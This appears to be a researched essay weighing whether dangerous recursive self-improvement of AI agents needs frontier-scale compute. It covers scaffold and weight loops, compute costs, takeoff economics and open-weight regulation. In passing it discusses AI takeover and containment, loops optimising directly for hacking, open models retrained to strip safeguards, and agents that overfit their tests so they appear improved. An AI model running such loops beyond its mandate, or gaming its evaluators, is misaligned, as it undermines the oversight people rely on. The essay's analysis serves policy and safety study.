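# Does dangerous recursive self-improvement require frontier-scale compute?

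## What self-improvement and frontier-scale compute mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, itself included, and the improved system carries out the next round. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now run loops of this general kind at very different scales. A researcher can download a language model and leave it overnight to rewrite the code of the agent it drives (an agent is a program that lets a model act through tools), using one graphics card that rents for a few dollars an hour. A company can put thousands of agents to work on the design of its next model, in data centres that cost it tens of billions of dollars a year. The question is whether the researcher's loop could become dangerous, or whether danger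 requires computing power on the company's scale.

Whether dangerous recursive self-improvement requires frontier-scale compute matters for some regulation. A frontier-only rule applies only to developers or models above a size threshold, which drafters usually set in training compute (the computation that produces one model's weights) or revenue. If a dangerous self-improvement loop can run below that threshold, the rule does not cover it.

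### Three loops, by what they change

An agent has two parts, the weights and the scaffold (or harness). The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, and the code that decides what happens next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what each system improves. A slightly trimmed version of its scheme gives three self-improvement loops.

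The self-improvement loop that uses the least compute changes the scaffold and leaves the weights unchanged. The agent reads its own code and a record of its failures, proposes an edit, and runs the edited version on a set of tasks. An evaluator (a test or scoring program) measures whether the edit helped. The loop keeps edits that help and starts the next round from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, works this way. All of the compute goes into running a finished model, and the changes are ordinary text that a person can read.

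A different loop changes the weights of an existing model. The model produces practice problems, solutions or scores for its own answers, and a training program adjusts the weights towards the outputs the evaluator approved. The adjusted model then produces the next batch. The gains persist in the model, but Chen and colleagues point out that they are only as good as the signal the model generated for itself.

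Self-improvement can also happen through the research process that produces new models. AI systems write the training code, propose and run experiments, and find better algorithms, and the benefit arrives in a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes a company partway there. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the directions. Anthropic also let a group of agents run one research project from start to finish, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result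 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Many university groups could afford $18,000, but that figure excludes the cost of training the model that did the work, which those groups could not have trained themselves.

The loops overlap. A better scaffold improves a research agent, which may then work on scaffolds itself. Chen and colleagues also treat the evaluator as a separate category, since a system can rewrite its own definition of "better". Nearly all the papers they surveyed instead study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed external test and eventually converges.

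### What people call recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers several different claims, which Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sorted in a short research note. Some writers use it whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models. Others use it only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. A third group requires full autonomy. Anthropic's essay, for example, reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor without people, "given enough compute".

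Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected nearly thirty publications since Good's and found that most of the terms they coined were never used again. One exception is "software intelligence explosion", which means runaway progress from better algorithms alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic essay, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of the older phrase, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get a compounding speed-up.

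Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* objects to the modern usage, arguing that the phrase originally meant something narrower. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2008, he meant a single running AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with, which an AI that automates a laboratory's research does not do. This is a fair account of the history, and none of the three loops matches Yudkowsky's description well. The scaffold loop comes closest because the agent edits the program it runs in, but most of its ability is in weights that those edits don't change.

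Whether self-improvement requires frontier-scale compute depends almost entirely on how it is defined. One graphics card is enough if any feedback counts, but if only full autonomy counts, then by Anthropic's account no one has achieved it yet at any scale. The broad definition is more useful for comparing small loops with large ones, as long as the comparison then separates dangerous loops from harmless ones.

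### Two ways for a loop to be dangerous

A loop may be dangerous because it sustains itself: each round's improvement makes possible a next improvement at least as large, without growing outside help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an exact version of this, slightly stricter because they require progress to speed up and not merely to hold its pace. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Hold human labour and hardware fixed, and raise efficiency by 1%. Three quantities then matter:

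- *a*, the percentage by which the discovery of new improvements changes directly, because earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find;
- *b*, the percentage by which discovery rises for each 1% rise in AI capability;
- *c*, the percentage by which capability rises for each 1% rise in efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself when *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. In most industries that economists have studied, *a* alone is well under 1, so acceleration depends on whether AI's contribution makes up the difference. Good's argument has a gap because even if machines took over all of AI research, the sum could still be below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

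Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, would have to raise research effort by 15% for self-improvement to sustain itself. They put the actual increase at 9% since the arrival of coding agents. That is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate of a fourfold speed-up, which the economists think is an overestimate. On the data they had, the leading companies had probably not reached the threshold, though they expect the gain in research effort per point to be rising.

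The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether a self-improvement loop amplifies itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop as self-amplifying when the research productivity it returns outweighs the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, extra compute or staff multiplies both sides of that comparison, so progress speeds up without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. A rich laboratory can therefore make fast progress with a loop that would die out if its budget stopped growing, while a slow loop elsewhere is already compounding.

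Burtsev also shows that self-improvement can compound across laboratories even if no single laboratory could sustain it alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 of a unit in its own next round. Alone, the laboratory's gains shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. Now suppose there is a second, identical laboratory, and each unit of improvement at one also leads to 0.4 of a unit at the other. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next round, and their gains keep growing. The numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism would apply to small groups that publish their results as much as to large firms.

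The other danger does not require compounding. A self-improvement loop may stall after a few rounds and still leave behind a system above some hazardous level of ability, for instance in cyberattack. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale and each later round adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain always stays below 20. A system that starts 12 points below the hazardous level would pass it in the second round, while one that starts 30 points below would never reach it.

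Google DeepMind's stated concerns cover both dangers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes its concern that models could accelerate AI progress, possibly resulting in "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Acceleration is the first danger, and the second can put a powerful model in the wrong hands.

Self-sustaining and bounded loops may need very different amounts of compute. A self-sustaining loop has to keep up its returns round after round on a fixed stock of chips, so any bottleneck in experiments or training eventually limits it. A bounded loop only has to improve its starting model to the hazardous level, and someone else may already have done most of the work needed to get there. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain, a small group starts with the results of a training run it could never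 have afforded. It is therefore consistent to think that only a few companies could run a self-sustaining loop, but that thousands of people could run a harmful bounded one.

### Three kinds of compute, at three scales

Training compute, in the strict sense, is the compute used in the run that produces a model's weights. Developers use experiment compute to test ideas outside that run, for example by training small trial models, generating synthetic data, or training whole models they never release. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or, increasingly, to do research. A scaffold loop uses little besides inference compute. Retraining an existing model also takes some training compute, and the research process uses all three kinds.

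Final training runs account for the smaller part of developers' spending on research and development compute, though public discussion often treats them as the whole cost of a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with a tenth of it on final runs. Two much smaller Chinese developers showed a similar pattern. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what laboratories spend on inference for research. They found only a statement from OpenAI in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

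All three are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. An H100-class data-centre card can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and Denain and Wu price an hour of its use at $1.50 to $3.00. They assume that large training runs achieve 15 to 35% of the theoretical peak.

Universities own hundreds or thousands of such cards. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* page lists 1,144 in Harvard's cluster after an expansion in 2026. The institute gives a peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which probably counts a hardware shortcut for matrices with many zeros, since 1,144 H100s would reach only 1.1 × 10¹⁸ at the ordinary rate. A few campuses have more cards. UT Austin (2025) announced that it had passed 5,000.

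The leading companies have far more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, at about 615,000. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

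The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table uses this run as a common yardstick, assumes all hardware runs at 30% of its peak speed, and ignores that one card lacks the memory for such a run.

| | FLOP in a year | Cost per year | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100-class card | 9 × 10²¹ | $13,000–26,000 (rented) | 53,000 years |
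| University cluster (1,144 cards) | 1 × 10²⁵ | $15–30 million (at the same rent) | 47 years |
| Leading company (OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | about $50 billion (2026 budget) | 11 days |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The company row counts the whole fleet, though about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. The conversion to 16-bit FLOP is also approximate, because the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) are based mainly on chips' speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

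Frontier-scale compute means roughly as much compute as the leading companies have at a given date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. The claim that a self-improvement loop needs frontier-scale compute can therefore mean that it needs a fixed amount, which smaller organisations may reach a few years later, or that it needs as much as the leaders have at the time, which smaller organisations by definition lack. People on both sides of the argument use both meanings without distinguishing them.

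Compute thresholds also tend to count only the compute used in training. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold adds nothing to its model's training compute, however long it runs, so the compute it uses would not count toward such a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

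## The case that only frontier laboratories can run a dangerous loop

A rule with a size threshold is sensible if developers below the threshold cannot do the harm in question. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted in November on the discussion forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues that this is true at least of harm from self-improvement. At the start of the piece, danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models. That creates a commercial interest in keeping them legal, though people without that interest hold similar views.

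danielms considers recursive self-improvement the biggest current problem with AI, because it leads to increasingly powerful systems until nobody can contain one of them. danielms argues that outside regulation should stop frontier development, since the companies will not restrain themselves, but that open-weight models could stay legal. In danielms's view, current open-weight models are not "intelligent or long-running enough" to start improving themselves. Even if they were, laboratories behind the frontier could not use them for this, because training and research take "tons of compute". danielms also says that the models frontier companies use internally are far ahead at AI research and, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic, thinks the gap is probably widening.

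The point about intelligence may not last long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at about four months, so a judgement about the models of November 2026 could be out of date by spring. The point about compute would survive better open-weight models, and most of the case rests on it. No one writer sets out every step, but with the help of others who share parts of the view it runs like this:

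1. Self-improvement becomes dangerous when it produces stronger models. Better scaffolds around the same model are not enough.
2. Producing a stronger model takes many large experiments and then a large final training run.
3. The AI systems that do the research use a lot of inference compute themselves.
4. Only a few companies have enough compute for all of this.
5. So rules on those companies are enough for now.

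### Why a better scaffold would not be enough

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, which danielms links to on compute, describes language models as fast at reasoning and slow at learning. They produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed but gain deep new skills only when someone builds the next model, which takes weeks to months. On this account, an agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools may make better use of its existing skills, but it needs a new model to gain deep new ones.

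*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt loops that use little compute. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, and one researcher with one machine can now use them to do this. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and the best researchers track many measures at once. Lambert writes that over 90% of the challenge in post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

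Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that people who hold an open-weight model can use it "but not improve upon it". He was among those who objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to publish its work. At the time, these critics imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory.

The same essay also points out that anybody can download a model's weights and retrain it to hack, so "improve" in the first premise must mean an increase in general ability. The premise is most open to challenge here, because a bounded loop could make a model dangerously capable in a single field without making it stronger overall, although a self-sustaining loop probably needs models that keep getting better at research.

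To refute the premise, someone would have to start with an open-weight model below a hazardous level of capability, let a loop that uses little compute change only the model's scaffold, and show that the resulting agent passed that level on tasks it had not practised. The fair comparison is with a competent scaffold written by people, because almost any loop looks impressive when it starts from a bad scaffold.

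### Why a stronger model would take large experiments

The argument depends more on this premise than on any other. If experiments that use little compute were enough to produce stronger models, a few companies would still own most of the chips, but that would no longer show that outsiders can't run a dangerous loop. The premise about scaffolds matters less, because if it were false, the argument could still apply to self-sustaining loops, though not to bounded ones.

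A simple model of AI research in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows why size might matter. Researchers test many ideas in small experiments, then run the best one at scale, where only a fraction of the gain, called *transfer*, carries over. If an idea makes a small model 10% better and transfer is 0.3, the large model improves by 3%. A group with small machines can find the 10% gain but has no direct way to learn whether transfer is 0.3 or zero. Judging which small results will hold up is part of what the field calls research taste. Laboratories that can afford large runs have an advantage because they can train this judgement by checking their predictions against the results. However, ronbodkin built the model to forecast dates and assumed this structure without testing it.

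*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* also rejects two ways around the compute requirement. It argues that using smaller models to go faster would fail because even current frontier models are probably not quite sufficient to learn to automate building their successors. Chips that generate text faster would not help much either, because the model would still have to perform the same number of operations. For the final run, Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, gives a billion dollars as a plausible cost of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a new model.

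Diminishing returns increase the compute required. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball gives the sceptics' rule of thumb that ten times the compute takes a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and another ten times takes it to 99.9%. Ball counters that developers steadily find more efficient methods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the efficiency gain at roughly fourfold per year at an individual laboratory. Most of it comes from many small changes to model designs, training data and software.

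The dispute is over whether people need a large cluster to find such changes. In the comments under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, one reader attributes more than 90% of algorithmic progress to the growth of compute, while another says the data support that argument less well than it seems. Anthropic could help settle this, but as Tom's Hardware pointed out, its report on self-improvement does not break down how much recent progress came from the loop and how much from extra compute, more data and human-led research. In their note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list training compute, inference compute and experiments among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they do not think the evidence for any of them is overwhelming.

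The clearest refutation would be a series of models, each better at AI research than the last, from a group whose compute stayed small and fixed. Weaker evidence against the case would be methods found in small experiments that kept nearly all their benefit in frontier-sized runs. Outsiders could then make the discoveries, although they would need somebody else's cluster to use them fully. A new kind of learning could also overturn the premise. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows that someone might at any time invent a system that learns efficiently as it runs, which would not have to wait for the next training run to improve.

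### What automated researchers cost to run

OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on how much its researchers use coding agents. The median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to Willison's (2026) description of the chart on his weblog. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of users went from around $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

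A hundred automated researchers, each using $600 of inference a day for 250 working days, would cost $15 million a year. Renting Harvard's 1,144-card cluster for a year would cost about the same. A university could not easily pay this, but it could pay for five or ten automated researchers. Anthropic's agents completed their project on supervising stronger models with about $18,000 of compute. The cost of inference therefore limits how many automated researchers a small group can run, but does not prevent it from running some.

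The premise matters more if the number of agents is decisive. Piper expects the companies to use research teams of hundreds of thousands of agents. Lambert, however, thinks extra agents soon add little, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions and someone still has to find useful work for them all. If Lambert is right, having the largest inference budgets gives the companies less of a lead than the size of those budgets suggests. An experiment could test this by giving the same research problem and the same amount of compute for experiments to a team of ten agents and a team of ten thousand. If the ten made most of the progress that the ten thousand made, a lack of inference compute would not be what keeps small groups from running a dangerous loop.

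### How few companies have enough

The premise about ownership has the best support, provided it covers only the companies at the very top. Lambert counts two or perhaps three laboratories with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Epoch AI's figures support a somewhat longer list, since even the smallest of the five developers it covers has roughly 500 times the compute of Harvard's cluster. Amodei seems to count more broadly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that proposes principles for AI legislation, he writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Building powerful AI is a looser standard than running a self-sustaining loop, so his count may not conflict with the narrower ones.

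Efficiency discoveries could help the largest companies stay ahead. In a video for Anthropic's investors, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown explains the "compute multiplier". If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25, or use the 100 to train one that would have taken 400. Brown adds that multipliers stack and apply to whatever hardware a company already has. A fourfold multiplier would have added the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and would add about 3,400 to Harvard's cluster. A secret discovery therefore widens the absolute gap between them, and even if everybody learns it, the ratio stays the same.

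A developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute could refute the premise by matching their best models. This would be weaker evidence if the developer had trained on the leaders' outputs, because it would then depend on them to advance. Renting also complicates the premise, because a developer can use a cluster without owning one. The need for compute therefore limits the number of organisations that can spend billions of dollars without anyone noticing.

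### Barnett's bottlenecks and Howard's rule

In response to Anthropic's June essay, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, said that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes the remark among other sceptical reactions. Barnett was casting doubt on the loop in general, including at Anthropic. His remark supports limiting rules to frontier laboratories only if we also assume that compute, if it holds back a company with some of the world's largest clusters, should hold back a university or a hobbyist far more.

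Data is a less obvious advantage for the companies. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that the data for superhuman ability in most fields outside coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy, in which case companies with many customers would collect the most. In ronbodkin's model, AI overtakes the top human experts in June 2027 if it quickly learns to judge what has real value, as opposed to what scores well, and in February 2029 if it learns this slowly. Forethought replies in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that progress in software consists partly of learning the same things from less data, so an AI working inside a data centre might design a method that needs far less experience of the outside world. Forethought expects the shortage of data to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

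Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, also singled out the leading company, but for different reasons. Under his proposal, which Willison reproduces, the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use that model for frontier AI research, while all other developers should be free to use it. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stay where it is "by definition", and that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He would prefer to open up self-improvement as widely as possible rather than slow it, and his proposal is a challenge to companies that say they want it slowed.

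Its target was Anthropic, which was using its best model for its own research while limiting what customers could do with Claude Fable 5. Hidden safeguards made that model less effective at frontier work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew the policy after researchers objected. The company did not restrict most coding work, which would include most work on scaffolds, so its choice of tasks fits the view that dangerous self-improvement means building large models.

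Howard's reasoning does not depend on outsiders being short of compute, but it holds by definition only until somebody catches up. It would clearly be refuted if a company that was not in the lead used the leader's model to build a better one. The frontier would then have advanced, and the ban would pass to the new leader while the old one was free to try again. The ban would slow progress if the runners-up were far behind, but hardly at all if several companies were close together. It also does nothing about bounded loops, because thousands of people could bring weaker systems up to a hazardous level without moving the frontier, if the best model had already passed that level.

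### Enough for now or enough permanently

danielms claims only that open-weight models are not the *immediate* problem. That version of the conclusion can be true even if every premise about compute has an expiry date. It would fail if someone outside the rules ran a dangerous loop while the rules were in force, or if one of the few companies with enough compute were beyond the reach of the governments that made them.

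The claim that rules for frontier laboratories alone would be enough permanently is much harder to support, because it requires the dangerous level of ability to rise with the frontier. If that level is fixed, compute multipliers keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. Repeating the Grok 4 training run with the original methods would take Harvard's cluster about 47 years. After three years of progress at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, the cluster could reach the same result in about nine months, provided the university knew the new methods.

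A self-improvement loop that is months behind the frontier may be harmless because everyone else has better AI to defend themselves with. Alexander makes a version of this argument about AI takeover. If the leading companies had aligned their own models, their six-month lead over open-weight models would give people time to prepare, and defence would keep the advantage afterwards. But the argument depends on that alignment, which Alexander says nobody yet knows how to achieve. It is also weaker for misuse by people, because a fixed level of skill at hacking or biology may be enough to cause harm. Alexander suspects that open-weight AI will not be sustainable in the long run, and is content to wait for that to become clear before anyone restricts it.

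## The case that cheap loops on open-weight models are enough

An agent can improve even if its underlying model doesn't. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid (2026) argues that a frozen model, one whose weights never change, "can climb on its own" if it has an honest evaluator and an environment it can write to. An evaluator is honest if the agent can raise its score only by doing better work. A writable environment lets the agent save new tools or instructions and use them in its next task.

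Some developers now build agents for this purpose. The coding agent Pi comes with four tools and short instructions, and its model can write and load more tools as it works. DeepSeek's harness lets users replace almost every part, including the control loop. Schmid also describes a 17-hour run in which an agent edited the scaffold around Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and raised K3's score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks.

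Schmid draws no conclusion about regulation. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, does: protections aimed at high-compute models leave serious holes for low-compute ones. But Puri, a researcher at RAND, is writing about people who misuse small models, and self-improvement loops play no part in the argument. No author appears to state the full case against frontier-only rules. Assembled from people who each hold part of it, the case is:

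1. An open-weight model already contains the results of an expensive training run, so anyone who downloads it starts where that run ended.
2. Better scaffolds and light retraining add real ability for small sums.
3. A better scaffold also makes the agent better at finding the next improvement.
4. Thousands of groups can search in parallel and share what works.
5. A loop can be dangerous without running away, if it lifts a model past a hazardous level of ability.
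6. So rules that bind only frontier companies leave a gap.

The conclusion could hold without some of these premises. A bounded loop can be dangerous even if scaffold improvements never compound, and one group may be enough even if groups never share anything. But a small group needs a capable model to start from and a way to improve it with little compute, so the first two premises are essential.

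### Frontier compute, spent once

The first premise implies that frontier-scale compute was necessary at some point. The model's developer had to pay for the training run, and usually for a larger amount of experiment compute before it. The disagreement is about whether the next user has to pay for that compute again. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. One H100-class card running at 30% of its peak speed would need about 1,100 years to perform that many operations, but its owner can download the finished weights in hours. The largest models don't fit in one card's memory, so the owner may have to rent several.

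On this view, danielms is right that outsiders can't afford to train a frontier model, but wrong to infer that they would need to, because they can start from a downloaded open-weight model. Once a group has got everything it can from that model, it has to wait for someone to release a stronger one, so its long-run progress depends on other people's training runs. This gives governments one opportunity to act, because training a capable open-weight model requires a large cluster, and governments could regulate the developer before release.

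*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that open weights spread quickly and irreversibly after release, and that nobody can monitor their use centrally. A developer can test a model only with the scaffolds that exist at the time, but users may still be running it years later with much better ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that open-weight models need their own margin of safety because developers lose most of their means of fixing problems after release. A corrected version helps only if users choose to adopt it.

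### Whether the added ability is real

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, compare two low-compute ways to improve an agent. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take longer but are more stable and carry over to more tasks. The system in *SIA* (2026) changes both its scaffold and its weights, and people supply only a task description and a program that checks the answers.

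The second premise is still one of the argument's two weak points, because a higher benchmark score does not always mean a more capable agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the agent from changes to the program it is writing. A successful repair shows that the program works under the conditions tested, but is little evidence of whether the agent will do better next time. Developers may also use related tasks to suggest edits, choose between them and measure the final score, so an agent that has adapted to its tests can appear to have improved in general. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy, under matched conditions, on tasks that played no part in the updates, and reporting costs and anything that got worse.

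Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) meet much of this standard in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent. They gave every version the same budget per task and chose between versions using scores that the agent under revision never saw. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks was weather forecasting, which had no counterpart among the tasks used for selection.

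That is good evidence that the gains were more than memorised answers. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because all four benchmarks test the same activity, editing code to improve a number. The agent that proposed the rewrites ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the agents under test ran on Gemini 3 Flash, both closed models. The experiment is therefore evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show that an open-weight model could run the whole loop.

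But a dangerous loop may not need to produce general ability. In *'The Karpathy Loop'*, Kahn (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as writing that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". A program can easily check whether an agent has broken into a test computer, so a loop could work directly on hacking. It has no comparably easy way to check whether a new pathogen would spread. Chen and colleagues find a similar pattern in the research they surveyed, with self-improvement strongest where a formal proof checker or similar tool judges the result and weakest where a model judges its own work. The second premise is therefore more secure for cyberattack than for general ability.

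### Whether better scaffolds lead to still better ones

The third premise is the other weak point. Improvement compounds only if the agent gets better at redesigning agents, and getting better at fixing bugs does not necessarily make it better at that.

Srikanth and colleagues used what they call an ignition test to check whether the loop's improvements compound. They took an agent that AIDE² had produced halfway through its run, had it propose the next rewrites, and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. Each agent led three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the other, which may be a sign of faster improvement. With only three runs each, the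 researchers call the result inconclusive, and they found it prohibitively expensive to run enough for a firm answer.

Schmid's argument doesn't establish the third premise either. Schmid calls a system "recursive" only if it also makes its own evaluator stricter without gaining the power to cheat it, and knows of no public system that does this. The Kimi K3 run produced no evidence that the updated agent had become better at finding its next change.

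There is also a mathematical reason to expect compounding to end if the weights stay fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, score an agent's work from 0 to 1. Let *B* be the highest score within the agent's reach, *V*₀ its starting score, and *η*₁, *η*₂, *η*₃ and so on its expected gains in successive rounds. If *B* stays fixed, then

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

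An agent that starts at 0.6 and can't get past 0.9 can gain at most 0.3 in total, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must shrink towards zero.

A change to the scaffold might raise *B*. For example, an agent might write a script that tests code in isolation and keep it for later rounds, which would let it make repairs it previously couldn't check. As long as the agent keeps making discoveries like this, its gains need not shrink. But it eventually reaches a final limit set by its weights, and only changing the model can raise that limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume both that scaffold changes can raise *B* and that the final limit exists.

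If both assumptions hold, a loop around a frozen model might speed up for a while but would eventually reach a limit. That would seriously weaken the argument for a cheap runaway loop, but it would matter much less for the rest of the case, because the limit could still be above a hazardous level. Nobody has measured where the limit is. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, though they have not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it a series of scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep tools. If each new scaffold let the model solve tasks it had never solved in many earlier attempts, that would show that scaffolds extend what the model can do.

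Most existing evidence suggests that gains from self-improvement don't compound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. It hypothesizes that lasting improvement requires a system to form and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself it is improving. But nearly all published loops use fixed evaluators, which cap the measured gains, so the levelling off is only limited evidence about loops that could set themselves harder tests.

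### Thousands of groups with the same model

Karpathy also states the hope behind the fourth premise most clearly. In March 2026 he let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, then ran the same program overnight on his company's data. The first version imitated a single PhD student, and according to Kahn, Karpathy wants the next to imitate a research community.

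Many people already modify open-weight models, some of them to get behavior the developers tried to prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards.

More groups don't necessarily mean more ability, however. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't achieve more than the best single agent could, though it may take less time. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. The researchers gave 55 software repairs to 30 agents built on two Claude models, and a majority of the agents failed on 23 of the repairs. A thousand groups that download the same model would probably also fail on many of the same tasks.

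Groups that share code can combine their work as well as pick the best answer. A scaffold that includes one group's testing script and another's memory system might solve tasks that neither group's agent could solve before. In Burtsev's model, such exchanges let improvement compound even when no group could sustain it alone. The language model's weights still limit every group, though groups that use different models would have different limits.

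Karpathy's plan for frontier laboratories also has agents promote the best ideas from small models "to increasingly larger scales". Small groups would still need somebody else's computing cluster for that stage.

### From a hazardous level to a gap in the rules

A system can do harm on modest hardware without any self-improvement. Puri estimated that ten V100s, data-centre cards several generations old, would be enough to run a disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning or deepfake campaign, with the size of each campaign based on past cases. Puri also analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, though developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks.

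This supports part of the fifth premise, that ability above some fixed level can be harmful on a small budget. The rest is harder to establish. The case for new rules on self-improvement presumably rests on harms worse than fraud and disinformation, serious as those are. That case requires a level of ability at which small groups could cause a catastrophe, and the level would have to be close enough to today's open-weight models for a bounded loop to reach it.

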